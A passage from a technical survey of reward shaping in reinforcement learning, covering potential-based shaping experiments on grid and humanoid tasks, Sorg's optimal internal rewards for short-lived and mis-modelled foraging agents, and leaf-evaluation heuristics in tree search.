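| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

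On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential improved on no shaping with both views, though the advantage was only borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to the area.

The unshaped agent struggled to find the opening. In the first 50,000 steps of training, 61 per cent of its episodes ended in lava, but by the end of training it almost never died. It ran out of time instead, and in 88 per cent of those episodes it had not crossed the line. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, so it gives the agent the information it lacks. The straight-line potential rises towards the goal whether or not there is lava in between.

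On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, the unshaped agent did so well that it left little room for shaping to help. With the smaller view, agents shaped with either potential did worse on average than the unshaped agent. The drop was statistically significant for the straight-line potential (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had a larger drop, but it wasn't significant (p = 0.22) because it came mostly from a few training runs that failed completely.

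### A reward for dying

During the first 500,000 steps on LavaCrossing with the 7×7 view, 22.5 per cent of the unshaped agent's episodes ended in lava, compared with 53.3 per cent for the agent trained with the straight-line potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase because terminal states are given a potential of zero. As with Parr's falling pole, the other potentials are negative, so the step that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward, −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, by straight-line distance, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping total over a whole episode is 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so shaping favours neither outcome. But early in training the agent has hardly ever reached the goal, and the shaping reward for stepping into lava is one of the strongest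 signals it receives.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest-path potential also gives the agent 0.5 for dying halfway along its route, yet with the 7×7 view it raised early deaths only to 28.9 per cent. Presumably the straight-line potential does more harm because it also leads the agent up to the lava. With the 5×5 view, early deaths were 18.7 per cent without shaping, 43.0 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 58.2 per cent with the straight-line potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the comparison of death rates as exploratory, though the difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping is large relative to its margin of error.

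Lowering the potential on squares next to lava, the obvious repair, made no detectable difference to learning. The reduction was about 0.12 from the straight-line potential, and 56.3 per cent of early episodes ended in lava. The agent loses 0.12 when it steps next to the lava and gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The lowered squares also include the approach to the only opening. Potential-based shaping cannot add a lasting penalty for death, so a designer who wants one has to put it in the objective reward or give up policy invariance.

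### A reward for standing still

The second side effect appears when the shaping reward for an ordinary step is split in two:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The agent receives the second even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, this second part adds 0.01 per step. An agent that stood at the start forever would collect a discounted total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same discounted shaping total as walking to the goal, so standing still forever has no advantage. Without discounting, though, 324 steps on the starting square add up to 3.24, while the same term adds only about 0.1 to a successful episode of 20 steps. PPO relies on rewards over short stretches and on the critic's estimates, rather than working directly from complete discounted returns, and this version also rescaled the rewards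 during training.

On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, 3 of the 10 training runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Nearly all their training episodes ran out of time, and at the end of training the agent went in loops on every test map. None of the unshaped runs failed in this way. In the failed runs, the agent collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77 in an episode that timed out, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 in one that reached the goal. This is consistent with the agent having learned to rely on the per-step term for reward.

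Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential of every non-terminal state by 1, so that standing still gave a small negative reward instead of a small positive one. Loops remained about as common, and 2 of 10 new training runs never learned. The shift also reduced the reward for the final step into the goal by 1, a drawback that Müller and Kudenko describe. Half of the runs still had a success rate below 5 per cent after 500,000 steps. The per-step term alone therefore doesn't explain the failures.

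Another possible explanation comes from the equivalence between shaping and starting values. If the critic's estimates drop by exactly Φ, the shaping cancels out of every update, and the agent learns as though there were none. For that to happen, the critic has to infer Φ from what the agent sees. But Φ depends on the agent's place on the whole map, and many places look alike through a small window. Wiewiora left this case open in 2003, suggesting that shaping might offer an agent with a restricted view of the state something that starting values couldn't. Shaping seems to have done so on LavaCrossing, but it may have hurt learning on SimpleCrossing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this explanation or the other one they suspected, the rescaling of rewards.

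They did plan a test of whether shaping helps more when the view is smaller. They counted the steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal, and detected no effect of view size. The margins of error were wide, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

### The bonus that broke the task

As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment. The agent did not learn in any of the 20 training runs, 10 on each task.

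The agent can step forward, turn around, step back and turn around again in six actions. Repeating this loop forever earns a discounted total of up to about 2.0, about as much as walking to the goal. Almost every test episode under the greedy rule ended in a loop. On LavaCrossing, only 7.7 per cent of early episodes ended in lava, the lowest share in the study, so a designer who looked only at deaths would have chosen this reward, even though it was the only one under which the agent learned nothing.

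The potential-based version used the same straight-line distances, so the difference in results came from the form of the reward. The gain from the shortest-path potential is harder to interpret because that potential carries information from a map the agent can't see. The experiments don't separate the value of this information from the value of delivering it as a shaping reward. Giving the critic the shortest-path distance directly would be one way to test this. The study also covers only two small tasks and one algorithm with default settings, and ten training runs per condition are few when one to three may fail outright.

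### Potentials without a map

Designers often have no map to compute a potential from. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own estimates instead. At each update, a state's potential is its highest current action value multiplied by η, a number the designer chooses. The potential is therefore uninformative at first and improves as the agent learns. Because the potential changes with the estimates, no fixed potential produces the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a starting table of action values doesn't apply.

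Adamczyk and colleagues proved that a table learner converges, with the same ranking of actions as before, if η is between −1 and (1 − γ) / (1 + γ). For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. They tested values from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari video games, with a neural network in place of the table. With the best of six settings picked for each game, the score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and got worse in 6, but picking settings this way overstates the method's benefit. The median score across all games rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human performance. An η of around 2 worked best overall, which is about 400 times the largest value covered by the proof.

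It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that for the simplest kind of value learning, their method is equivalent to learning without shaping, with the rewards divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. The Atari agents used a more complicated update, but a larger learning rate might explain part of their improvement too.

### A humanoid that learns to run

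Most of the early evidence for potential-based shaping came from grids and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints. The objective reward was mostly for running and turning at the commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky or wasteful movement. They added rewards for keeping the torso upright, keeping the body 0.6 metres high, and holding the legs straight and symmetrical. One version gave these rewards directly at every step, which can change the optimal policy. The other used the same three quantities as potentials and rewarded only improvement.

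Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted formula could make training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the algorithm kept discounting. This is the shortcut Parr describes, and it gives up strict policy invariance. It also removes the per-step term, which, with positive potentials, would have slightly reduced the robot's reward for every step it spent in a good posture.

The potentials barely sped up learning but made it more consistent, with a variance across ten training runs of 0.946, against 1.905 for the direct rewards and 2.025 for no hints. Without hints, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, which probably kept it from falling early in training but later made it fall in fast turns. Both kinds of hint corrected this. A policy-invariant reward can't correct a flaw in the optimal policy, so the inward gait was probably a suboptimal behavior learned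 early in training, which the potentials helped the robot avoid.

The two versions differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weights of the hints from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. With the potentials, performance on the objective reward changed little. With large direct rewards, the robot pursued the hints at the expense of running, and the reward for an upright torso did the most harm because a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct reward kept the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had guessed. With the potential, the robot ran with its body about 4 centimetres higher and earned slightly more objective reward.

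## A fishing agent with too little time: a reward that reverses the designer's preferences

An agent may run out of time before the benefit of a difficult policy outweighs the effort of learning it. Sorg's thesis demonstrates this with the Fish-or-Bait experiment, in which the best internal reward for some lifetimes reverses the designer's ranking of the agent's two foods.

### Worms and fish

The environment is a 6-by-6 grid with some barriers. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right corner has an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It needs to bring a worm as bait to eat a fish, and it can carry only one worm at a time. If it eats on the way to the fish, it eats the worm.

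The objective reward is 0.04 for a worm, 1 for a fish and 0 for a step without food, and the designer judges the agent by its undiscounted total over a fixed lifetime. In the worm corner, the agent can eat a worm on every step, earning 0.04 per step. A fishing trip takes at least 12 steps (one to pick up the worm, five to reach the fish, one to eat and five to return), so fishing earns at most 1/12, or about 0.083, per step. Once the agent knows how to fish, it can earn up to about twice as much per step by fishing as by eating worms.

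The agent uses Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. It observes its square, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished otherwise. It doesn't observe the time, so it can't take account of how much of its life is left.

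Each candidate internal reward assigned one number between −1 and 1 to each of the three hunger levels. Sorg tried 39 values for each level, spaced more finely near zero, which makes 59,319 combinations. Limiting the numbers to this range excludes nothing important, because multiplying all three by the same positive factor doesn't change the agent's behaviour if its table starts at zero. The search covered lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000.

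For comparison, Sorg also ran the agent on the objective reward plus a constant, and chose the best constant for each lifetime. The constant keeps the designer's ranking of the foods but affects how the agent explores.

### The best reward for each lifetime

The results are averages over 200 runs.

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Main source of return |
|---|---|---|---|
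| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

With the objective reward plus a constant, the agent needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to switch to fish. The best internal reward did better at every lifetime, but its lead was small for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps. The lead then grew quickly and levelled off at about 450 units of return at 40,000 steps.

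The agent that was rewarded for fish needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Suppose it earns nothing until then and f per step afterwards, while a worm-eater earns 0.04 per step almost from the start. Over a life of T steps, fishing pays if

f × (T − 12,000) > 0.04 × T

A switch at 26,000 steps implies that f is about 0.074, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps, which is plausible given the minimum of 12. By the same calculation, if fishing only becomes worthwhile for the comparison agent at 40,000 steps, that agent must need about 18,500 steps to learn it. Fishing for the extra 6,500 steps would bring in about 480, close to the measured lead of 450. So in long lives, the best reward seems to help mainly because the agent learns to fish sooner.

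### Why punish the better food?

Over a life of 20,000 steps, eating worms earns a return of about 800. Fishing takes 12,000 steps to learn and then earns about 590 in the remaining 8,000. The agent can learn the optimal policy, but doing so would reduce its return by about a quarter.

In a life of under 12,000 steps, the agent has no time to learn to fish, so the reward for fish hardly matters. In the middle range, learning to fish becomes a risk, because random actions occasionally lead the agent to a fish, and a reward of 1 could gradually draw it away from the worms. A strongly negative reward for fish prevents this. The agent can't judge for itself whether fishing is worth learning, because its discount factor gives the same weight to the next hundred or so steps whether its life lasts 10,000 steps or 50,000. By searching for a separate reward for each lifetime, Sorg builds the length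 of the agent's life into the reward.

From 26,000 steps on, the negative reward for eating worms discourages the agent from eating its bait. The agent has to carry a worm down the grid to catch a fish, and early in learning, the value of the fish hasn't yet spread back through the table to the squares along the way. Even a small immediate reward for eating the worm can then distract the agent from fishing.

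A simpler problem shows that this reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the grid. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among K actions. Each action has a fixed reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which the agent can discover only by trying the action. After t tries, the chance that the agent has found the best action is at most t/K. With a million actions, the agent could easily run out of time before finding the best one.

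The agent could instead settle for the first action with a reward of at least 1 − d. Finding one takes about 1/d tries on average, however many actions there are. While searching, the agent loses about half a unit per try compared with the best action, for a total of 1/(2d). Afterwards it loses about d/2 per step, for a discounted total of about d/(2(1 − γ)). Choosing d = √(1 − γ) makes the two losses equal, for a combined loss of about 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the agent accepts the first action with a reward of at least 0.9 and loses about 10 in total. With unlimited actions, Thompson sampling, a standard method that aims for the best action, would lose 50 because it would never repeat an action.

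Russo and Van Roy build a willingness to settle, which they call satisficing, into the algorithm, whereas Sorg's agent uses an ordinary algorithm and settles for worms because of its reward.

### A clumsier agent

When Sorg raised the exploration rate, the switch from worms to fish moved to longer lifetimes. One random action in six is "eat". If the agent takes random actions 10 per cent of the time, it has roughly an 8 per cent chance of eating the bait during a five-step carry. At 50 per cent, the chance is about 35 per cent, and random moves also make the trip longer. Fishing then takes longer to learn and yields less once learned, so the agent needs a longer lifetime before fishing overtakes eating worms.

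The best reward therefore depends on both the task and a setting of the learning algorithm. Two agents on the same grid, with the same lifetime and the same designer, can need opposite rewards because one of them acts at random more often.

### Would a potential have worked?

Although the reward that punishes fish changes the optimal policy, the experiment provides little evidence against potential-based shaping because the only potentials it tested were constants. When there are no terminal states, adding the same number to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential.

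By Wiewiora's equivalence, the constant only sets the starting values in the agent's table. A constant of −0.05 is equivalent to starting every entry at 5. Eating a worm on every step forever has a discounted value of 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4. If the entries start above 4, untried actions look better than worms and the agent keeps exploring, but if they start below 4, it is likely to settle for worms. Sorg's best constants crossed this threshold at a lifetime of about 40,000 steps, the same lifetime at which the comparison agent switched to fish.

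A constant potential gives the agent no guidance about where to go. A more informative one could rise as the agent carries a worm towards the fish, and again as it returns empty-handed to the worms. Eating the worm on the way would then bring an immediate loss. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 account by Laud and DeJong in which shaping helps by shortening the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. A potential could give the agent feedback at every step as it carries the worm, instead of only when it eats the fish.

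This kind of guidance worked on Müller and Kudenko's 25-by-25 grid. With a potential based on the exact number of steps to the goal, the Q-learner quickly reached the optimal policy, as long as the potential suited the starting values.

Suppose a well-matched potential let the fishing agent learn in 2,000 steps instead of 12,000. Fishing would then earn more than eating worms in any life longer than about 4,300 steps. Over 20,000 steps it would earn about 1,340, compared with 800 for worms, so the reward that punishes fish would make the agent do much worse. Such a potential would contain knowledge of the grid that Sorg's three-number rewards can't express, so comparing the two would partly measure the value of that knowledge. A poor potential might not help, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar found with straight-line distance in a maze with lava.

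A potential might also keep the agent eating worms when its life is short. If carrying a worm had a very low potential, picking one up would bring a large immediate loss, and the agent might avoid it for thousands of steps. Fishing would still be the optimal policy, but the agent might die before discovering this. Sorg didn't test potentials that vary between states in this environment, and acknowledges that the comparison doesn't cover every reward that keeps the designer's ranking.

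For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward reverses the designer's preferences, but it does only slightly better than the objective reward with the best constant, which is policy-invariant. Where its advantage is 450, the best reward ranks fish above worms, as the designer does. Fishing is presumably still the optimal policy under that reward, just as stepping right was with the −1 in the corridor. Fish-or-Bait is therefore good evidence that the optimal policy can be the wrong target for a short-lived learner, but much weaker evidence that the designer has to change the optimal policy to steer the learner elsewhere.

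### Ten thousand steps without food

Singh and colleagues describe another short-lived learner, for which potential-based shaping looks less promising. A Q-learning agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. In one version of the task, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000. The objective is the total amount eaten.

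Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open, and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference made the agent practise opening boxes during the foodless half of its life, so it was ready when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. With the best reward based on eating alone, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Under some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

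A potential that favoured opening boxes would help only if it still influenced the agent after 10,000 steps without food. Singh and colleagues argue that its influence would fade, because an agent gradually unlearns its starting values. They add that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use when an agent's life is too short to learn it. They didn't test an agent with a potential, but the argument is convincing for states the agent visits often. A designer who knew when the food would arrive could change the potential at that moment without losing policy invariance, but the best reward in the experiment worked without that knowledge.

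### When the lifetime changes

A reward fitted to one lifetime can be wrong for another. An agent with the best reward for 20,000 steps would keep eating worms if it lived for 50,000, and by the earlier arithmetic it would earn about 2,000 instead of 2,800. An agent with the fishing reward would earn about 590 instead of 800 if it lived for only 20,000. A designer who is unsure how long the agent will run has some reason to prefer a potential, because an agent given one can still learn to fish if it lives longer than expected.

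The reward can also change during the agent's life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, train a neural network to compute the internal reward from everything that has happened to the agent so far. They calculate how a small change to the network would alter the agent's learning, and through it the objective return over the rest of its life. They then adjust the network to increase this return, which avoids testing thousands of fixed rewards.

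In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes, then moves when the next lifetime begins. A good reward has to encourage the agent to explore until it finds the goal and then to keep returning to it. Zheng and colleagues found that learned rewards could do both. The rewards also worked for other kinds of learning agent and when the effects of actions changed, whereas methods that transfer a policy did not adapt well. But a reward acts more slowly than a transferred policy, because it affects behaviour only after the agent has learned from it. The reward network also has to train over many simulated lifetimes first.

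## Foraging agents with wrong world models: rewards that change behaviour permanently

The fishing agent was short of time, and a well-chosen potential might have helped it learn faster. Other agents have plenty of time and plan as far ahead as they need to, but no fixed potential can help them because they plan with a wrong model of their world.

This follows from the policy-invariance theorem, which holds for every transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant whatever the dynamics are. An agent's world model is also a transition function, even when it is wrong, so the theorem applies to it too. If the agent plans fully in its model, potential-based shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same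 amount, so the agent acts as before, except perhaps where two actions tie. It therefore gathers the same experience and makes the same mistakes if it updates its model from that experience.

The same result holds for related agents. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the shift to the "soft" action values of agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove it for potentials that vary with time, so a planner that accounts for a timetable of changing potentials would also act as before.

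### A wall that isn't there

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a fixed model with a wall between squares 3 and 4, although the real corridor has none. On square 2, its best plan is to step left for 0.2, because the reward of 1 seems unreachable. The designer tries to draw it to the right with potentials of 1, 5 and 10 on squares 2, 3 and 4. In the robot's model, a step right now earns 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, but stepping back earns −4.1, and staying on square 3 earns −0.5 per step. Stepping left at once is worth 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Going right, coming back and then stepping left is worth about −0.84, and going right and pushing against the wall forever is worth −1. The robot still goes left, as it would with any other potentials.

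Replacing the 0.2 on square 1 with −1 raises the robot's average objective return, starting from square 2, from 0.2 to 0.68. The robot's best plan is now to avoid square 1 and earn nothing. On square 3, both directions look equally good, so it picks one at random. Eventually it pushes against the imaginary wall and ends up on square 4, one step from the goal.

The test by Skalse and colleagues showed that this change doesn't alter the optimal policy in the real corridor. But it does alter the optimal policy in the robot's model, as any reward must if it is to influence a full planner. A designer could in principle find a reward that corrects the agent and is also policy-invariant in the real world, but it can't be potential-based, and checking it requires knowledge of the real world. Partial knowledge may not be enough. Jenner and colleagues prove that even if the designer knows which moves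 are impossible, potential-based rewards are the only additive rewards that are safe under all the remaining possibilities, as long as the agent might be able to choose which of the possible next states it reaches.

### A worm the bird can't see

Sorg and colleagues tested two foraging birds that have wrong world models and plan without a depth limit, one in a single environment and the other in two. The designer's reward is again 1 per worm. Each result is an average over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, so the speed of early learning has little effect on it.

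One experiment uses the three dead-end corridors from the test of planning depth, but the bird now observes only its own location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. It builds its model by counting. If it has taken an action ten times after a given observation and found a worm three times, the model gives a worm a probability of 0.3 the next time. The model treats the current observation as the whole state and predicts that an action the bird has never tried will change nothing.

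With the designer's reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. Sorg reports that the planning bird tends to get stuck checking the same place, and the rules of the task may explain this. After each meal, the new worm appears in a different corridor, so the corridor the bird has just emptied stays empty until it eats somewhere else. Each wasted visit lowers the model's estimated chance of finding a worm there, but never to zero, and the bird may have no evidence of food anywhere else.

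The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found was 0.147 for eating plus a recency bonus of

0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action after the same observation. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus. An action the bird hasn't used for ten steps earns 90 per cent of the maximum. The bird holds its history fixed while it plans, so a plan may involve collecting the same large bonus many times over. But once the bird takes the action, the bonus collapses, and the next plan leads somewhere else. The bonus weighs nearly seven times as much as the worm. Sorg explains this by the errors in the model, because the bonus has to outweigh false predictions that food is nearby as well as encourage exploration.

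With this recency bonus, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, or about one every 13 steps. Sorg and colleagues also built an agent that keeps track of where it has looked since its last meal and uses its beliefs about where the worm might be to plan. That agent ate 0.1153 worms per step, or about one every 9 steps. The bird with the bonus reached almost two-thirds of that rate, even though its model still couldn't predict where the worm was.

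### A room where the sensor fails

In the Dark Room experiment, the bird always sees the worm's location but sometimes doesn't know its own. The worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. A dark room in the middle of the map covers two squares, and the bird's location sensor gives the same reading on both. Each move goes astray with probability 0.1.

The model pools everything that has happened after the reading "dark", so if the bird has sometimes come out at the top and sometimes at the bottom, the model includes a chance of going in at the top and coming straight out at the bottom. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side and eats 0.0138 worms per step.

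Sorg and colleagues looked for a reward that would make the bird avoid places it models badly. Each time it moves, the bird compares what happened with the model's prediction. If the model gave an outcome probability p, the error is 1 − p when the outcome occurs and −p when it doesn't. The bird keeps a running average of these errors, moving it a tenth of the way towards each new one, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that average. (The model predicts location, food and hunger separately, and the penalty averages over the three.)

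This measure distinguishes a random world from a wrong model. Suppose a move works 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts success with probability 0.9. The errors are 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the tenth time, so they average zero. Now suppose the model gives the two exits of the dark room equal chances, but the bird always leaves on the side where it entered. The error for that exit is 0.5 every time, so the running average approaches 0.5. The square of that average approaches 0.25, compared with about 0.005 from chance fluctuations in the first case.

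At first, the bird's model is inaccurate everywhere, so a penalty for model error could discourage it from learning anything. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the bird has tried the action in similar circumstances. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for unfamiliar actions.

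With this reward, the bird took the long way round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, more than six times as many as with the designer's reward. The best agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903. This is a weaker benchmark than the belief-tracking agent in the corridors, because an agent that remembered which side it had entered from would probably walk through the room and eat more. Sorg didn't build that agent, so the gap between it and the bird is unknown.

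### The same reward in a wind

The weights came from a search that simulated the bird in the Dark Room with many candidate rewards, so they might have suited only that map. Sorg and colleagues tried them in a second environment, called Windy. A fan stands on the bottom middle square and always blows away from the worm. On the fan's square, a move fails with probability 0.95, and the fan blows the bird backwards.

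In the bird's model, the bird's next location doesn't depend on where the worm is, which is true everywhere except at the fan. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to push through the fan's wind, although walking round is quicker. Presumably the model again pools different situations, and so includes a chance that the wind will carry the bird towards the worm.

Sorg and colleagues also searched for the best weights in Windy. They tested a rounded version of the two sets of weights, with 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for unfamiliar actions. The table shows worms eaten per step.

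| Agent | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded reward | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The Dark Room reward achieved 97 per cent of the best result in Windy, and the Windy reward lost nothing in the Dark Room. It probably helps that the reward refers to the bird's own errors and not to particular squares. A potential based on distance to a goal would need recalculating for each map.

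The test is mild, though. Sorg and colleagues designed both environments for the same bird, and each contains one badly modelled spot that the bird can avoid by taking a slightly longer route. The two searches produced nearly identical weights (the Windy set was 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048), so the rounded reward was bound to be close to both. Sorg calls the result small and preliminary. If the only path to the food led through the dark room, the same penalty might keep the bird from the food altogether.

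### Why the reward must not fade

Exploration bonuses usually fade as the agent gains experience. The 1/(n + 1) bonus comes from a 2009 paper by Kolter and Ng, who showed that an agent with such a bonus soon performs nearly as well as one that plans its own learning perfectly. As the bonus shrinks, the agent returns to the designer's goal. A fading bonus works if experience removes the agent's limitation.

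In the Dark Room, experience can't correct the model's error. The sensor gives the same reading on both squares however often the bird visits, and the model can't store which side the bird came from. If the penalty faded, the bird would again plan with the designer's reward in a wrong model and return to the room. The bird in the corridors has the same problem, because its observations never include where it has already looked. Without the recency bonus, it would go back to checking an empty corridor. Sorg and colleagues conclude that some limited agents do best by exploring persistently and never converging. Sorg's thesis describes these rewards as explicitly intended to change long-term behaviour, whereas designers of shaping rewards try to avoid such a change.

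Sorg mentions an earlier case, from 1990, in which an agent's world changed over time but its model didn't allow for that. Sutton rewarded the agent for trying actions it hadn't taken recently, so that it would notice changes. Evolution may have done something similar with animals. Sorg cites an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless, because they are still bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal.

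A permanent reward has a drawback when the environment changes. Suppose someone installs a light in the dark room, and the bird's sensor starts to work there. The penalty should disappear, since it depends on the model's errors. But the bird updates its running average for a place only when it goes there, and it has learned to stay away. The bonus for unfamiliar actions has nearly faded by then, so the bird might avoid a good shortcut for the rest of its life. Sorg and colleagues kept their environments unchanged during each run, so their experiments didn't test this case.

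### Changed goals or extra memory?

The recency bonus arguably gives the bird extra memory as well as a new goal, because computing it requires a record of when the bird last took each action after each observation. The bird with the designer's reward has no such record. A fairer comparison would add the record to that bird's observations, but Sorg and colleagues didn't run one.

The objection is a good one for the corridors. A bird on the middle square of an empty corridor should go right if it hasn't yet checked the end and left if it has, but without memory it can't tell whether it has checked. No fixed rule that maps the current observation to an action can therefore make it check a dead end and then leave. Some of the gain must come from memory, although a memoryless bird could also get out slowly by acting at random.

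A later experiment in Sorg's thesis supports this. It used an algorithm that adjusts the internal reward in small steps during the agent's life, in whichever direction seems to raise the objective return. In a slightly different version of the unseen-worm task, one set of birds had a reward with a separate adjustable number for each observation-action pair, and no memory. These birds did poorly at every planning depth. Birds whose reward included a recency bonus improved, and those that planned more than one step ahead improved a lot.

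But memory isn't always necessary. In another of Sorg's experiments, the birds could see the worm, but their fixed model left out the walls between the corridors. With a reward that didn't use memory, birds of every planning depth Sorg reports eventually reached the best possible rate of eating, although they took more than ten times as long as birds with a correct model. Birds that looked only one step ahead, and so didn't use the model, learned fastest, and those that planned deepest learned most slowly.

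Sorg proves that such a reward always exists. Take any table of scores C(o, a) for taking action a after observation o, and set the internal reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T̂(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)

Here T̂(o′ | o, a) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to observing o′ next. The formula is Bellman's equation rearranged, so an agent that plans fully in its model computes exactly the scores C as its action values. The designer can therefore make it follow any rule that depends only on its current observation, however wrong the model is. In the corridor with the imaginary wall, scores of 0 for right and −1 for left give a reward of 0 for every step right and −1 for every step left, and the robot walks straight to the goal. As before, a designer who can write down this reward already knows how the robot should behave, whereas Sorg's algorithm had to find that out by trial.

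The Dark Room seems closer to the case of the missing walls. The penalty for model error depends on past experience, but it gives the bird no information about which half of the room it is in. A designer who knew about the room could presumably get much the same effect with a fixed penalty for entering it. Most of the gain in the Dark Room seems to come from changing what the bird aims for.

Potentials can also depend on history, but Sorg and colleagues didn't test any that do. Bahrpeyma describes a 2016 method by Eck and colleagues that defines potentials over beliefs, but it requires an agent that already tracks its beliefs. A potential that rises with the time since the last visit to each square wouldn't work for the bird in the corridors, because the bird holds its history fixed while planning. The potential is therefore fixed within each plan, and it cancels out.

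A less obvious potential might work, namely the recency bonus that the bird earned on its last move. The shaping reward for each move is then γ times the new bonus minus the previous one. Over the bird's actual life, these rewards telescope, so they leave the ranking of policies unchanged, provided that a policy may depend on the whole history. But the bird treats its history as fixed when it plans, so the previous bonus is the same number on every imagined step. Subtracting a constant from every step's reward doesn't affect which plan is best in an endless task, so the bird would plan as if it received 0.99 times the recency bonus. It should then tour the corridors almost exactly as before, even though the shaping reward is formally policy-invariant. This effect depends on the bird's mistaken assumption that its history stays fixed.

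## Tree-search agents in a marble maze: potential-based rewards against unrestricted ones

A fixed potential can change the plans of an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, though not those of an agent that looks ahead without limit. In a search tree of depth two, the leftover term from the policy-invariance proof, γᵀΦ(s_T), is still large when the search stops.

In the corridor, the robot with this tree steps left from square 2 to get the reward of 0.2. Suppose the designer gives squares 2, 3 and 4 their optimal values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as potentials. The robot would then get 0.81 × 1 − 0.81 = 0 for moving two steps right and 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.61 for stepping left, so it now goes right.

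### Scores at the leaves

Game programmers had long dealt with the same problem in another way. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so in 1950 Shannon proposed scoring the positions where the search stops. These positions are the leaves of the planning tree, and the score L(s) stands for all the rewards beyond them. With this score, called a leaf-evaluation heuristic, a branch through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H is worth

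r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴL(s_H)

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that this is almost the same as potential-based shaping. If the designer removes the leaf score and uses L as a potential instead, the shaping rewards telescope and the branch is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

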